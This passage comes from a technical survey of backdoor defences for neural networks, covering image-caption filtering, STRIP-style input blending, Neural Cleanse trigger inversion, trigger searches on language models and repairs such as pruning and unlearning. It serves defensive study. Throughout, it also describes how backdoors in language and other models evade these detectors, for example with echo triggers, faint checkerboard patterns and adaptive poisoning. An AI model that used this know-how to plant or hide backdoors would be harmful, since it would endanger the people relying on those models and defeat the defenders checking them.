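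Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who can only poison the training data to evade their method. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) showed that an attacker who also controls the training can evade it by making poisoned and clean activations overlap. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) then presented attacks that reduce the separation by poisoning data alone.

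### When a picture and its caption disagree

Some training examples have two parts that should match. Models such as CLIP train on millions of captioned pictures and learn to give a picture and its matching text similar vectors. An attacker can put a trigger on a photograph of a deer and caption it as a banana, so that the picture and the caption are each valid but don't match.

A simple defence removes the pairs whose vectors are least similar, but many honest captions describe their pictures badly too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, use a method called CASCADE, which has two stages. In the first, a captioning model converts the picture's vector $x$ into a text vector $\hat t$ that represents what the picture shows. If $t$ is the vector of the actual caption and $\kappa$ is cosine similarity, the disagreement is

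$$\Delta=\lvert \kappa(x,\hat t)-\kappa(x,t)\rvert .$$

Suppose the deer picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its generated text. A correct caption with a similarity of 0.27 gives $\Delta=0.03$, and a banana caption with a similarity of 0.10 gives $\Delta=0.20$. Using the difference between the two similarities accounts for pictures that match every text poorly.

CASCADE fits three overlapping bell curves to the values of $\Delta$ and accepts the pairs that very probably belong to the lowest curve. It sets aside the 100 pairs with the largest $\Delta$ as suspect and leaves the rest undecided.

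The second stage uses only the captions. Poisoned captions name the same target and often follow the same templates, so their vectors lie close together. For each undecided caption, CASCADE computes $\alpha$, which is 1 minus its average similarity to the 100 suspects. It also computes $\alpha_i$ for each suspect in the same way, using the other 99. The *conformal p-value* then compares the new caption with the suspects:

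$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\geq\alpha\}}{101}.$$

If 60 suspects are at least as far from the group as the new caption, $p$ is 61/101, or about 0.60. The caption looks like a typical suspect, so CASCADE flags it. If only three suspects are that far away or farther, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04, and with a threshold of 0.05 CASCADE treats the pair as clean.

This comes with a statistical guarantee that a poisoned pair has at most a 5% chance of passing this stage, provided the suspects are a random sample of the poison. They aren't a random sample, since they are the pairs that disagree most. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the assumption as an approximation. The guarantee also doesn't cover false alarms or poison that the first stage has already accepted.

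They tested nine attacks on CC3M, a collection of about 3.3 million captioned pictures from the web, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a random clean one:

| Attack | AUROC | Clean pairs flagged when all the poison is caught |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Blended, Trojan, ISSBA, WaNet, mmPoison, SIG | 0.9999 each | 3.2 to 4.1% |
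| Label-consistent | 0.9453 | 11.5% |
| BadCLIP | 0.9358 | 15.4% |
| Average of all nine | 0.9867 | 5.8% |

The two hardest attacks probably produce less disagreement, because label-consistent attacks aim to keep labels correct and BadCLIP optimises its trigger in the vector space that images and text share.

Most of the false alarms in the first row come from requiring the detector to catch every poisoned pair. The AUROC is 0.9999, so on average a poisoned pair looks more suspicious than 99.99% of clean pairs. A defender willing to miss a few of the hardest-to-detect poisoned pairs could keep nearly all the clean data.

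DAO, CASCADE's closest competitor, flagged 7.9% of clean pairs on average, but some of its reported figures are inconsistent. On BadNets, it reportedly caught every poisoned pair while flagging 2.06% of clean pairs. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.979, but the paper gives 0.953. The size of CASCADE's lead is therefore uncertain.

Training on the pairs that CASCADE kept lowered the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 0.12%. Accuracy on ImageNet was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% after training on clean data. Both stages were necessary, because with the first stage alone, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

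Chen, Li and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows it, makes the triggered pictures resemble the target captions and varies the captions' wording. Catching every poisoned pair then required flagging 11.4% of clean pairs. Filtering reduced the attack's success rate from 78.7% to 11.0%.

The evidence does not cover very small attacks, since the lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.3%, or about 10,000 pairs in CC3M. If an attacker added only 50 pairs, at least half of a list of 100 suspects would be clean. The method tolerates some clean pairs in the list. In a separate test with 50 suspects, 40 of them clean, the AUROC was still between 0.88 and 0.92.

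### Mixing an incoming picture with others

CASCADE can't readily screen pictures at the time of use, when they arrive without captions. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead relies on the fact that a strong trigger produces the target class whatever else is in the picture. It blends the incoming picture with clean ones, typically 100, and runs the blends through the network. Blending an 8 with a 3 should make the network's prediction uncertain, but if the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the prediction should stay 7.

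STRIP measures this with entropy. If the network gives class $i$ the probability $y_{n,i}$ for blend $n$, the average entropy over $N$ blends is

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

Suppose the network assigns three classes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for a blend made from a clean input. The entropy is $0.5+0.5+0.5=1.5$ bits. For a blend made from a triggered input, it might assign 0.99 to the target class and 0.01 to another, so the entropy is $0.014+0.066=0.08$ bits. STRIP flags an input if the average entropy across its blends is below a threshold.

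The formula measures the uncertainty of the network's prediction for each blend, not how much the predictions vary between blends. If the network confidently classified four blends of a clean picture as 5, 3, 0 and 7, the average entropy would be near zero, and STRIP would wrongly flag the picture. Taking the entropy of the averaged probabilities would give 2 bits and avoid this mistake.

The defender sets the threshold without seeing a trigger. On digits, the entropy of clean pictures had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. If entropy is normally distributed, 1% of clean pictures fall below $0.196-2.33\times0.074\approx0.024$. At a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a small square trigger and none of the triggered photographs or traffic signs. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and the check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an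 ordinary prediction.

Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the network on randomly labelled blends of triggered pictures, so that triggered inputs no longer have low entropy. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, so a defender who measured it would notice.

STRIP's designers acknowledge that it can miss triggers that work only on certain source classes, such as one that turns a 1 into an 8 but leaves other digits alone. Blending obscures the 1, so the backdoor no longer activates and the entropy rises. In a master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Neural Networks*, Belluomini (2022) found that STRIP missed more than 98% of inputs with such triggers on digits and pictures of clothing. With triggers that worked on every class, it missed between 0.15% and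 15.15% at a false-alarm rate of 3%. The attacker in this experiment also altered the training code, so the results don't show how easily someone who could alter only the data could do the same.

A trigger also has to still work after blending for STRIP to detect it. Blending with equal weights would halve the strength of a checkerboard trigger, from 10 brightness levels to 5, which could make a faint trigger harder for STRIP to detect than a bold one.

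### Mixing words and sounds

*BackdoorMBTI* includes STRIP among its defences partly because entropy applies to any type of data. The mixing step is harder to adapt, because the blend must still be an input that the model can process. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, developed STRIP-ViTA, a version for vision, text and audio. Images are easy to blend because a weighted average of two images stays within the pixel range. Blending unrelated images also worked, such as mixing traffic signs into photographs of animals and vehicles.

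Texts can't be averaged, so STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of the words in each copy of an input with words from other texts, choosing those most characteristic of their source. For film reviews, which have only two classes, it takes the words from reviews of the opposite class. This cut the share of missed triggers from 10.3% to 2.05% at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

Word replacement can delete the trigger. The film-review trigger had seven words in a text of 100, and replacement removes all seven from only about 7% of copies. It removes a one-word trigger from 70% of copies, which then behave like clean text. Gao, Kim and colleagues tested triggers of one to 15 words and found that shorter ones were generally harder to detect, although the one-word trigger worked only 70% of the time.

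For audio, STRIP-ViTA adds another recording to the incoming one. The sum of two loud recordings can exceed the format's limit, and clipping would then distort the sound. Averaging the two keeps the result in range but halves the trigger's amplitude. Gao, Kim and colleagues describe simple addition and don't mention any adjustment.

These are the shares of triggered inputs that STRIP-ViTA missed, in attacks where the attacker controlled the training:

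| Task | Missed with 3% false alarms | Missed with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and traffic signs | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.1% |
| Spoken digits, one-dimensional network | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Spoken digits, network that reads spectrograms | 5.45% | 7.8% |

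The STRIP-ViTA abstract gives lower average miss rates, 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio. The text figure matches the average of two models and leaves out a third, at 3.5%. The audio figure covers one network and excludes recordings whose trigger failed to work. That exclusion is reasonable because those recordings do no harm, but STRIP-ViTA still missed 5.45% on the other network. For images, detection was perfect except on a traffic-sign model that other researchers had backdoored, where STRIP-ViTA missed 7.3% at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

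An echo trigger usually gets past STRIP-ViTA on audio. Belluomini mixed each recording with a copy of itself delayed by 0.5 or 1 millisecond, too short for people to hear as a separate sound. STRIP-ViTA missed 76.6 to 97.2% of the triggered recordings, depending on the delay, the amount of poisoned data and the false-alarm rate. The attack succeeded only 82 to 86% of the time, so some of the missed recordings were harmless, but most must have activated the backdoor.

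Mixing in another person's speech probably hides the echo trigger. When a sound overlaps with a copy delayed by 1 millisecond, the two cancel at 500 Hz, 1,500 Hz and so on, which leaves regular gaps in the spectrum. The added speech has no echo, so it fills these gaps. A burst of noise would still be there after mixing, whereas the echo is a property of the whole recording.

Models with two inputs raise a similar problem. *TIJO* (2023) tested STRIP-ViTA on models that answer questions about pictures, using backdoors with one trigger in the picture and another in the question. Both triggers have to survive STRIP-ViTA's mixing for the answer to stay the same.

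### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Suppose a table has a million rows, of which 0.1% are poisoned. A test catches 90% of the poison and falsely flags 1% of clean rows. It removes 900 of the 1,000 poisoned rows and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged rows are poisoned. If $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, $t$ the share of poison caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, this percentage is

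$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Half of the flagged rows would be poisoned only if the false-alarm rate $f$ fell to about 0.09%. Few of the tests above have reported results at a rate that low, and STRIP-ViTA missed up to 37% of triggered texts even at a rate of 0.5%.

Removing all the flagged rows eliminates nine tenths of the poison and 1% of the clean data. Whether that stops the attack depends on how many poisoned examples it needs. The 100 poisoned rows that remain would be too few for some attacks, but *Checkerboard* needed only 20 pictures.

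Most of these tests look for unusual examples, so the lost 1% also tends to contain a disproportionate share of rare but legitimate inputs. Suppose 5,000 of the clean rows come from a small group, such as speakers with an uncommon accent or computers that make very large backups. If the test flags 60% of this group and 0.7% of everyone else, the overall false-alarm rate is still 1%. But the group loses 3,000 of its 5,000 rows, and the model will probably serve it worse. Accuracy on a general test set would hardly change, so the defender has to measure false alarms separately for each group.

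A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If it also catches 90% of poison and independently flags 1% of clean rows, both tests will flag 810 poisoned rows and about 100 clean ones. However, both may flag clean recordings of an uncommon accent. If the second test flags half of the first one's false alarms, nearly 5,000 clean rows remain, and only 14% of the rows flagged by both tests are poisoned. It is safer to have people review flagged rows before deleting any. At 30 seconds a row, reviewing the 10,890 rows flagged by the first test would take about 90 hours.

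Triggers may be even rarer among incoming inputs. If a speech service receives a million requests a day, a test with a 3% false alarm rate would refuse about 30,000 legitimate requests. Many of these could come from the same people every day, because a voice that is flagged once will probably be flagged again, so asking them to repeat themselves wouldn't help much. The service could instead pass flagged requests to a second model trained on different data, since that model is unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

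## Searching a trained model for a trigger that could exist

The screening methods above need training data to sort or incoming inputs to test. Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither, but can still search the model for a trigger. *Trigger inversion* looks for a small change that makes the model assign almost every input to one class. Like the attacker, the defender has to consider which inputs are valid, because the search may find a change that no real input could contain.

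### A mask, a pattern and a penalty on size

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known version, and it is for image classifiers. For a clean network to classify every picture as a frog, each picture has to be changed a lot. If a backdoor links a white 4-by-4-pixel square to the frog class, changing 16 pixels is enough. The method therefore looks for a class that pictures can be moved into with an unusually small change.

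It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern replaces the picture there:

$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's position and $c$ is the colour channel. As with other blends of two valid pictures, the result needs no clipping. For each class $t$, the search adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimise

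$$\ell\big(t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}m_{i,j}$$

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the network answers $t$. The second is the size penalty, without which the search could simply paint a frog over everything. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures.

This gives one mask size per class. Suppose the sizes for seven classes are 12, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 10. The *anomaly index* divides a class's distance from the median by 1.4826 times that median distance, so the class with the smallest mask has an index of $78/14.8\approx5.3$. Wang, Yao and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

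All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. On a model that recognises 1,283 faces, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

The trigger that the search recovers may differ from the attacker's. In the digit network, the attacker's trigger was a square of 16 pixels, and the search recovered a mask of size 12 in the same place. In a face recogniser whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the trigger was a square of size 3,481, and the search recovered a mask of size 311 elsewhere in the picture.

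The outlier test also needs enough classes to compare. With only two, the median lies halfway between their mask sizes, so both are equally far from it and score $1/1.4826\approx0.67$, however small one mask is. The test can therefore never flag a detector whose only classes are attack and normal traffic.

The test is also weak against large triggers. On traffic signs 32 pixels wide, the index fell below the threshold when the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. The test also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small masks were then no longer unusual.

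A faint trigger can also need a large mask. Under the mask formula, raising a grey pixel from 120 to 130 takes $m=10/135$ with a white pattern, and lowering its neighbour to 110 takes $10/120$ with a black one. Over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, a checkerboard that shifts each pixel by 10 levels needs a total mask of about 80, five times that of the much more visible white square. *Checkerboard* reports anomaly indices of only 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on ImageNet pictures.

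The same paper also tested DeBackdoor, a detector that searches within a chosen family of triggers. It failed even when set to look for the right kind, faint additive triggers. For the true target class, its best candidates worked on 7% and 0.6% of pictures, against a threshold of 90%.

A recovered trigger's high success rate is weak evidence by itself that a model has a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on a clean image-and-text model and on versions with four different backdoors, and the recovered triggers worked on more than 99% of inputs every time. Neural Cleanse adjusts its penalty on mask size until the trigger reaches that rate, so only the size of the mask can distinguish the backdoored models from the clean one.

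### What rules about valid inputs change

Neural Cleanse may return a trigger that nobody could wear, such as a scatter of coloured pixels. Suppose the defender accepts only triggers that keep inputs in the valid domain, and let $s_i$ be the size of the smallest one that works for class $i$. This restriction can only increase $s_i$ or leave it unchanged, which makes false alarms less likely for clean classes. For the target class, $s_i$ can't exceed the size of the attacker's own trigger, because that trigger is valid and remains a candidate.

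This argument assumes that the defender's rules are right and that the search finds the smallest valid trigger. The search often won't find it when inputs are discrete or their values depend on each other. A program can adjust a mask in tiny steps, using the change in the network's output to choose the next step. But tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts, and changing a total in a table means changing its parts as well. For these inputs, the search has to try valid candidates one by one or pass through invalid inputs and then return to valid ones.

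Results from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran detection contests, suggest that detection depends on the kind of input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for detectors grouped under trigger inversion. The best AUROC in each round was 0.86 to 0.93 for image classification and 0.92 to 0.95 for the earlier text tasks, but only 0.71 for network traffic. Only one team appears in the traffic round, and that team scored 0.99 on Android apps, so strict format rules alone don't explain the low score.

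### Searching a catalogue of face accessories

Raj and colleagues require the trigger they find to be an object that someone could wear. They start much as Neural Cleanse does, by searching for any pattern that makes the model identify faces as a given person, with penalties on the pattern's size and on sharp edges. They clip the altered images' pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 when they test the pattern, but not while they optimise it.

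They then compare the pattern with pictures of 50 accessories: sunglasses, hats, false moustaches, masks and bow ties in various colours. For each accessory, the program finds the position and scale that best match the pattern, pastes the accessory onto clean faces and counts how many the network assigns to the suspected person. This search put the right type and colour in the top five 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying the accessories at many positions without using the pattern. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the figures were 68% and 38%.

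Deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all was harder. Raj and colleagues tested ten clean and ten poisoned networks and got an average AUROC of 0.817 over ten repetitions. If they flagged every network in which some object worked on more than 80% of faces, they caught 94% of the poisoned networks but also flagged half of the clean ones.

A false-positive rate of 0.5 makes the test nearly useless for screening. If ten of 1,000 downloaded networks had a backdoor, the test would correctly flag about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 495 clean ones. The rate is probably this high partly because 1,283 people and 50 objects give 64,150 combinations, and one that works is enough to flag the network.

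Raj and colleagues interpreted the false positives as accidental backdoors. They may be right, since a model that identifies most people as the same person when they wear a certain pair of glasses has a real weakness, whatever the cause. But finding that weakness doesn't tell the defender whether anyone poisoned the data. The catalogue also favoured the defender, because it contained slightly different versions of the same five types of accessory that the attacker had used. It might not include another type of trigger, such as a scarf.

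### From mixtures of tokens back to words

For text, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, let each position of the trigger hold a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. If $e(c_j)$ is the vector of token $j$, the position holds

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k/\lambda)}.$$

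The shares $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and the program can adjust the weights $w_j$ smoothly. (PICCOLO, another search for text triggers, also uses a mask over the vocabulary, according to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022).)

A mixture of 30,000 tokens isn't a word, though. The model has only received the vectors of real tokens, so its behaviour on mixtures is more or less arbitrary, and the search easily finds mixtures that produce the target class even in a clean model. A rule about valid inputs should exclude these meaningless solutions.

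Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ (a different quantity from the penalty weight above) brings the search back to real tokens by concentrating the share on one token. For three tokens with weights 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 2, and 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At 0.25, the top token has 98%. Starting at a low temperature doesn't work, because the search gets stuck on whichever token it happens to reach.

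Shen, Liu and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and check the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, they halve the temperature. If not, they multiply it by five, up to a limit of 2, and add random noise to the weights. They accept a trigger only when each position holds a single token and the loss is still small.

On TrojAI's test models, this method correctly classified 95.4% of sentiment models, 91.6% of models that find names in text and 90.5% of question-answering models as clean or backdoored. A method that relaxes tokens without changing the temperature correctly classified 76.6%, 68.6% and 69.5%. The defender needs 20 clean texts and a collection of models already known to be clean or poisoned to set the threshold.

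The search was less accurate, at 87.5%, on an attack that trains the model to respond only to the complete trigger phrase. That figure uses a threshold of 1, while the figures for two other stealthy attacks use 0.3, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to expect.

Other methods search only tokens in the vocabulary. *CSO-LLM* (2026) scores each token on its own, keeps the best few, tries adding every token to those in every order, and stops when a longer phrase no longer helps much. A vocabulary of 30,522 tokens has about 28 trillion possible three-token phrases, but extending only the best 100 phrases by one token produces about 3 million candidates, before counting the different orders.

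This shortcut works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), the trigger was "Tell me seriously", and "seriously" ranked among the top five tokens in all five poisoned models. It never ranked first, and the tokens above it included "blast", "relief" and the Romanian for "healthy". An analyst who didn't already know the trigger would have had little reason to pick "seriously".

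More recent tests recovered the whole phrase more often. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares the scoring method from *CSO-LLM* with a baseline on four models and two datasets. The *CSO-LLM* method recovered "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, and the baseline in 7 to 19. Both always found the single token "seriously". The *CSO-LLM* method recovered the trigger "Briefly" in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, and the baseline in none.

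A defender can also search for the attacker's chosen reply instead of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe BAIT, a method suited to backdoors that always produce the same sentence. A backdoored model tends to complete that sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each vocabulary token as the start of a reply to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with one particular text at high probability. On 125 language models, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, while five adapted methods that search for the trigger and reply together averaged 0.61.

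### Changing one column of a flow record at a time

Spelter and colleagues applied trigger inversion to flow records and found that transferring Neural Cleanse directly didn't work. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 columns per flow, and poisoned a neural network that classifies flows as benign or as one of several attacks.

The paper's main claim, that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough (100 flows in a training set of ten million), holds for some triggers and attacks but not all. For triggers in timing columns, such as the total time between packets, the paper reports nearly complete success at very low poisoning rates, averaged over four kinds of attack. But for brute-force attacks, the ASR was 28% at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 97% in tests with two poisoned columns.

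To find the trigger, they test each column separately and look for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network call most attack flows benign, for example 80% of them. They try three kinds of change:

- *Shift* adds $\delta$ to the column's value in every flow.
- *Override* sets the column to $\delta$ in every flow.
- *Sampling* replaces the value with one drawn from benign flows.

On its own, this search pointed to the wrong columns. In one model, the backdoor used the column for return packets per second, but the search ranked that column 21st. It needed a change of 4.0 in normalised units, while the column for variation in the time between outgoing packets needed only 0.48.

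Clean models are sensitive to some columns because those columns help distinguish attacks from normal traffic. Suppose a simple detector computes a score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots$ and calls a flow an attack if the score is above zero. A flow with a positive score of $r$ is classified as benign once column $i$ changes by $r/|w_i|$ in the right direction. A column that separates the two classes well has a large weight, so a small change to it is enough, even without poisoning. Spelter and colleagues also mention uneven classes, correlated columns and the network's design as causes of this sensitivity.

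They therefore compare the suspect model with a reference model of the same design. They train the reference by distillation, which means teaching it to copy another model's behaviour, using a small set of data that they trust. They run the search on both models and record, for each column, how much the smallest change differs ($d_i$) and how much the best success rate differs ($a_i$). After dividing each by its largest value over all columns, they combine them into a score:

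$$\frac{d_i+a_i+\sqrt{d_i^2+a_i^2}}{3}.$$

When flow duration was the trigger, it scored 1.070 and the next column scored 0.667. The returning packet rate also came first when it was the trigger. When the trigger was the total time between returning packets, that column came second with 0.889, behind the returning packet rate with 0.914. This last case contradicts the claim by Spelter and colleagues that the poisoned column consistently scores highest, though an analyst who checked the top two columns would have found the trigger.

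The score can't show whether a backdoor exists. Dividing by the largest value always gives some column $a_i=1$, and that column scores at least 2/3 even if $d_i$ is zero. Even a clean model would have a column that scores at least 2/3 if its success rates differed at all from its reference's.

Most of these changes don't describe traffic that anyone could send. A flow of 20 packets in 10 seconds has a rate of 2 packets per second. Changing only the duration to 40 seconds leaves the recorded rate at 2, but 20 packets in 40 seconds is a rate of 0.5. The experiment that poisons both the outgoing packet rate and the total packet rate has a similar problem, because the outgoing rate can never exceed the total.

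Timing is still a promising feature for a real trigger, since a sender can always wait longer. Waiting would change the duration, the gaps between packets and the rates together. Shortening a flow is much harder, and the columns for returning packets depend partly on the computer at the other end. A defender could search over delays instead of columns and recompute the whole row for each delay, so that every candidate could occur in real traffic. The one-column search fits a backdoor planted by editing a table. It may miss one planted with real packets, because each column would carry only part of the trigger. Spelter and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a trigger over several columns can dilute the signal.

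### Following the active paths

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* starts from data that may contain the trigger, so it doesn't need to generate candidate triggers. It applies to networks whose neurons output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. For any one flow, the neurons at zero drop out, and the rest of the network computes a weighted sum of the columns.

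Suppose one neuron computes $2x_1-x_2$, another computes $x_2-3x_1$, and the output is 1.5 times the first plus the second. When $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the second neuron outputs zero, so the output is $3x_1-1.5x_2$. Here $x_1$ contributes 6 and $x_2$ contributes −1.5. The connections still in use are called the active paths.

The method computes these contributions for every flow that the detector labels benign and groups flows with similar contributions. It then compares each group with the largest one and shows an analyst which columns differ most. If the analyst decides that a column carries a trigger, the program deletes the connections from that column to the first-layer neurons that flows in the suspicious group often activate. This requires no retraining.

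Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, who developed it, tested it on 1.9 million flow records with triggers in the time-to-live columns, as in Bachl and colleagues' attack. They poisoned 1% of the data. The share of attacks that the detector recognised was:

| Trigger | Without trigger, before repair | With trigger, before | Without trigger, after repair | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest time-to-live set to 66 | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
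| Highest set to 66 and lowest to 61 | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

The repair had almost no downside here. For the one-column trigger, 3,233 flows with a value of 66 were in the suspicious group and only three were in the main group. The separation was less clean with two columns, where 430 of the 3,573 triggered flows ended up with the normal ones.

This trigger could exist in real traffic, but it was easy to find. The highest time-to-live in the clean data ran from 62 to 64, so a range check based on trusted data would have caught the trigger's value of 66 without any analysis of the model. A trigger made of common values would be a harder test. The method also can't distinguish a backdoor from an innocent shortcut the model learned, so it needs an analyst.

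### Repairs and what they cost

Pruning switches off neurons that the backdoor seems to rely on. In Bachl and colleagues' tests, defenders could not reliably identify these neurons from clean data alone. A defender who has recovered a trigger can identify them better by comparing each neuron's activity on inputs with and without it.

Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the 1% of neurons that responded most were enough to operate the backdoor, but on traffic signs they had to remove about 30% to stop it. Other neurons could take over. They also tried *unlearning*, which means training the network briefly on pictures that carry the recovered trigger and their correct labels. The table includes a comparison with the same training on clean pictures only:

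| Repair | Task | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Traffic signs | 97.4%, about 0% | Down 5.1 points |
| Pruning | 1,283 faces | 97.2%, 1.6% | 97.6%, 81.4% |
| Unlearning | Traffic signs | 97.4%, 0.1% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| Unlearning | 1,283 faces | 97.2%, 6.7% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| Clean pictures only | Traffic signs | 97.4%, 95.7% | 96.5%, 92.0% |
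| Clean pictures only | 1,283 faces | 97.2%, 95.1% | 97.5%, 97.8% |

The large accuracy loss on faces came from pruning a layer with only 160 neurons, which clean and triggered faces shared. Pruning an earlier layer instead brought the attack success rate below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points. On traffic signs, training on clean pictures alone lowered accuracy even more than unlearning did, so the loss there seems to come from the extra training rather than from removing the backdoor.

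Testing a repair only on the recovered trigger can be misleading if that trigger differs from the attacker's. In the face recogniser where the search found a much smaller trigger in a different place, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Unlearning reduced the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.7%.

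Unlearning also worked on text. Shen, Liu and colleagues lowered the ASR on sentiment models from 98.0% to 5.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.2%.

Spelter and colleagues combined pruning with further training on clean flows. This cut the ASR for brute-force attacks to between 1% and 3% at four of the five poisoning rates they list. At 0.005%, the lowest rate at which the backdoor always worked, 26% of triggered attacks still succeeded, and they don't explain why. Reese and colleagues conclude from the whole TrojAI programme that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender can't be sure nothing is left.

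### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) aim to remove backdoors without searching for a trigger. They teach a language model new, harmless material together with ordinary data, then make it unlearn the new material, and report that existing backdoors disappear too. For the unlearning, they take the model's internal vector $h_0$ for the new material and train the current vector $h$ towards the opposite direction by minimising $1-\cos(h,-h_0)$, while continuing to train on ordinary questions.

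| Model | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after | Perplexity on short stories, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 93.6%, 1.0% | 98.3%, 98.6% | 5.73, 6.39 |
| Llama | 93.3%, 0.8% | 95.5%, 97.0% | 5.83, 7.28 |
| Qwen | 98.5%, 0.7% | 91.3%, 90.2% | 5.50, 6.13 |

(The paper gives different sizes for the Llama and Qwen models in its text and in its results.)

The repair uses quiz questions as its ordinary data, so clean accuracy may partly reflect extra training in answering questions. Perplexity on unrelated stories is a fairer measure of how much the repair harms the model, and it rose by 11 to 25%. A version with a stronger form of unlearning removed the backdoor nearly as well but raised perplexity by 67 to 95%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained further on the quiz questions alone, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the unlearning.

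Rachapudi and colleagues call the method knowledge-free, and it needs no guess about the trigger. But to decide whether a model has a backdoor, they measure how readily the model learns a new, artificial backdoor compared with a clean baseline model. This comparison requires a clean model, and someone who already has one of the same kind may prefer to use it instead of the suspect model.

### What each method assumes

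| Method | What the defender needs | What the trigger or backdoor must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean labelled pictures; more than two classes | A small patch that works on most inputs; few affected classes |
| Catalogue of accessories | Clean faces; a list of likely objects | An object similar to one on the list |
| Token mixtures | 20 clean texts; models known to be clean or poisoned | Something that a short string of tokens can imitate |
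| BAIT | Ordinary prompts | Any trigger, but always the same reply |
| One column at a time | Trusted flows for a reference model | A strong effect through a single column |
| Active paths | Data that contain the trigger; an analyst | Similar contributions from the same columns in every triggered flow |
| BackFlush | Ordinary data; a clean model for detection | No fixed form; tested on typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns |

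These methods are poorly suited to a topic trigger such as "Joe Biden". A topic has no fixed string of tokens for a search to recover. BAIT would find it only if the model always gave the same reply, and Rachapudi and colleagues didn't test topics.
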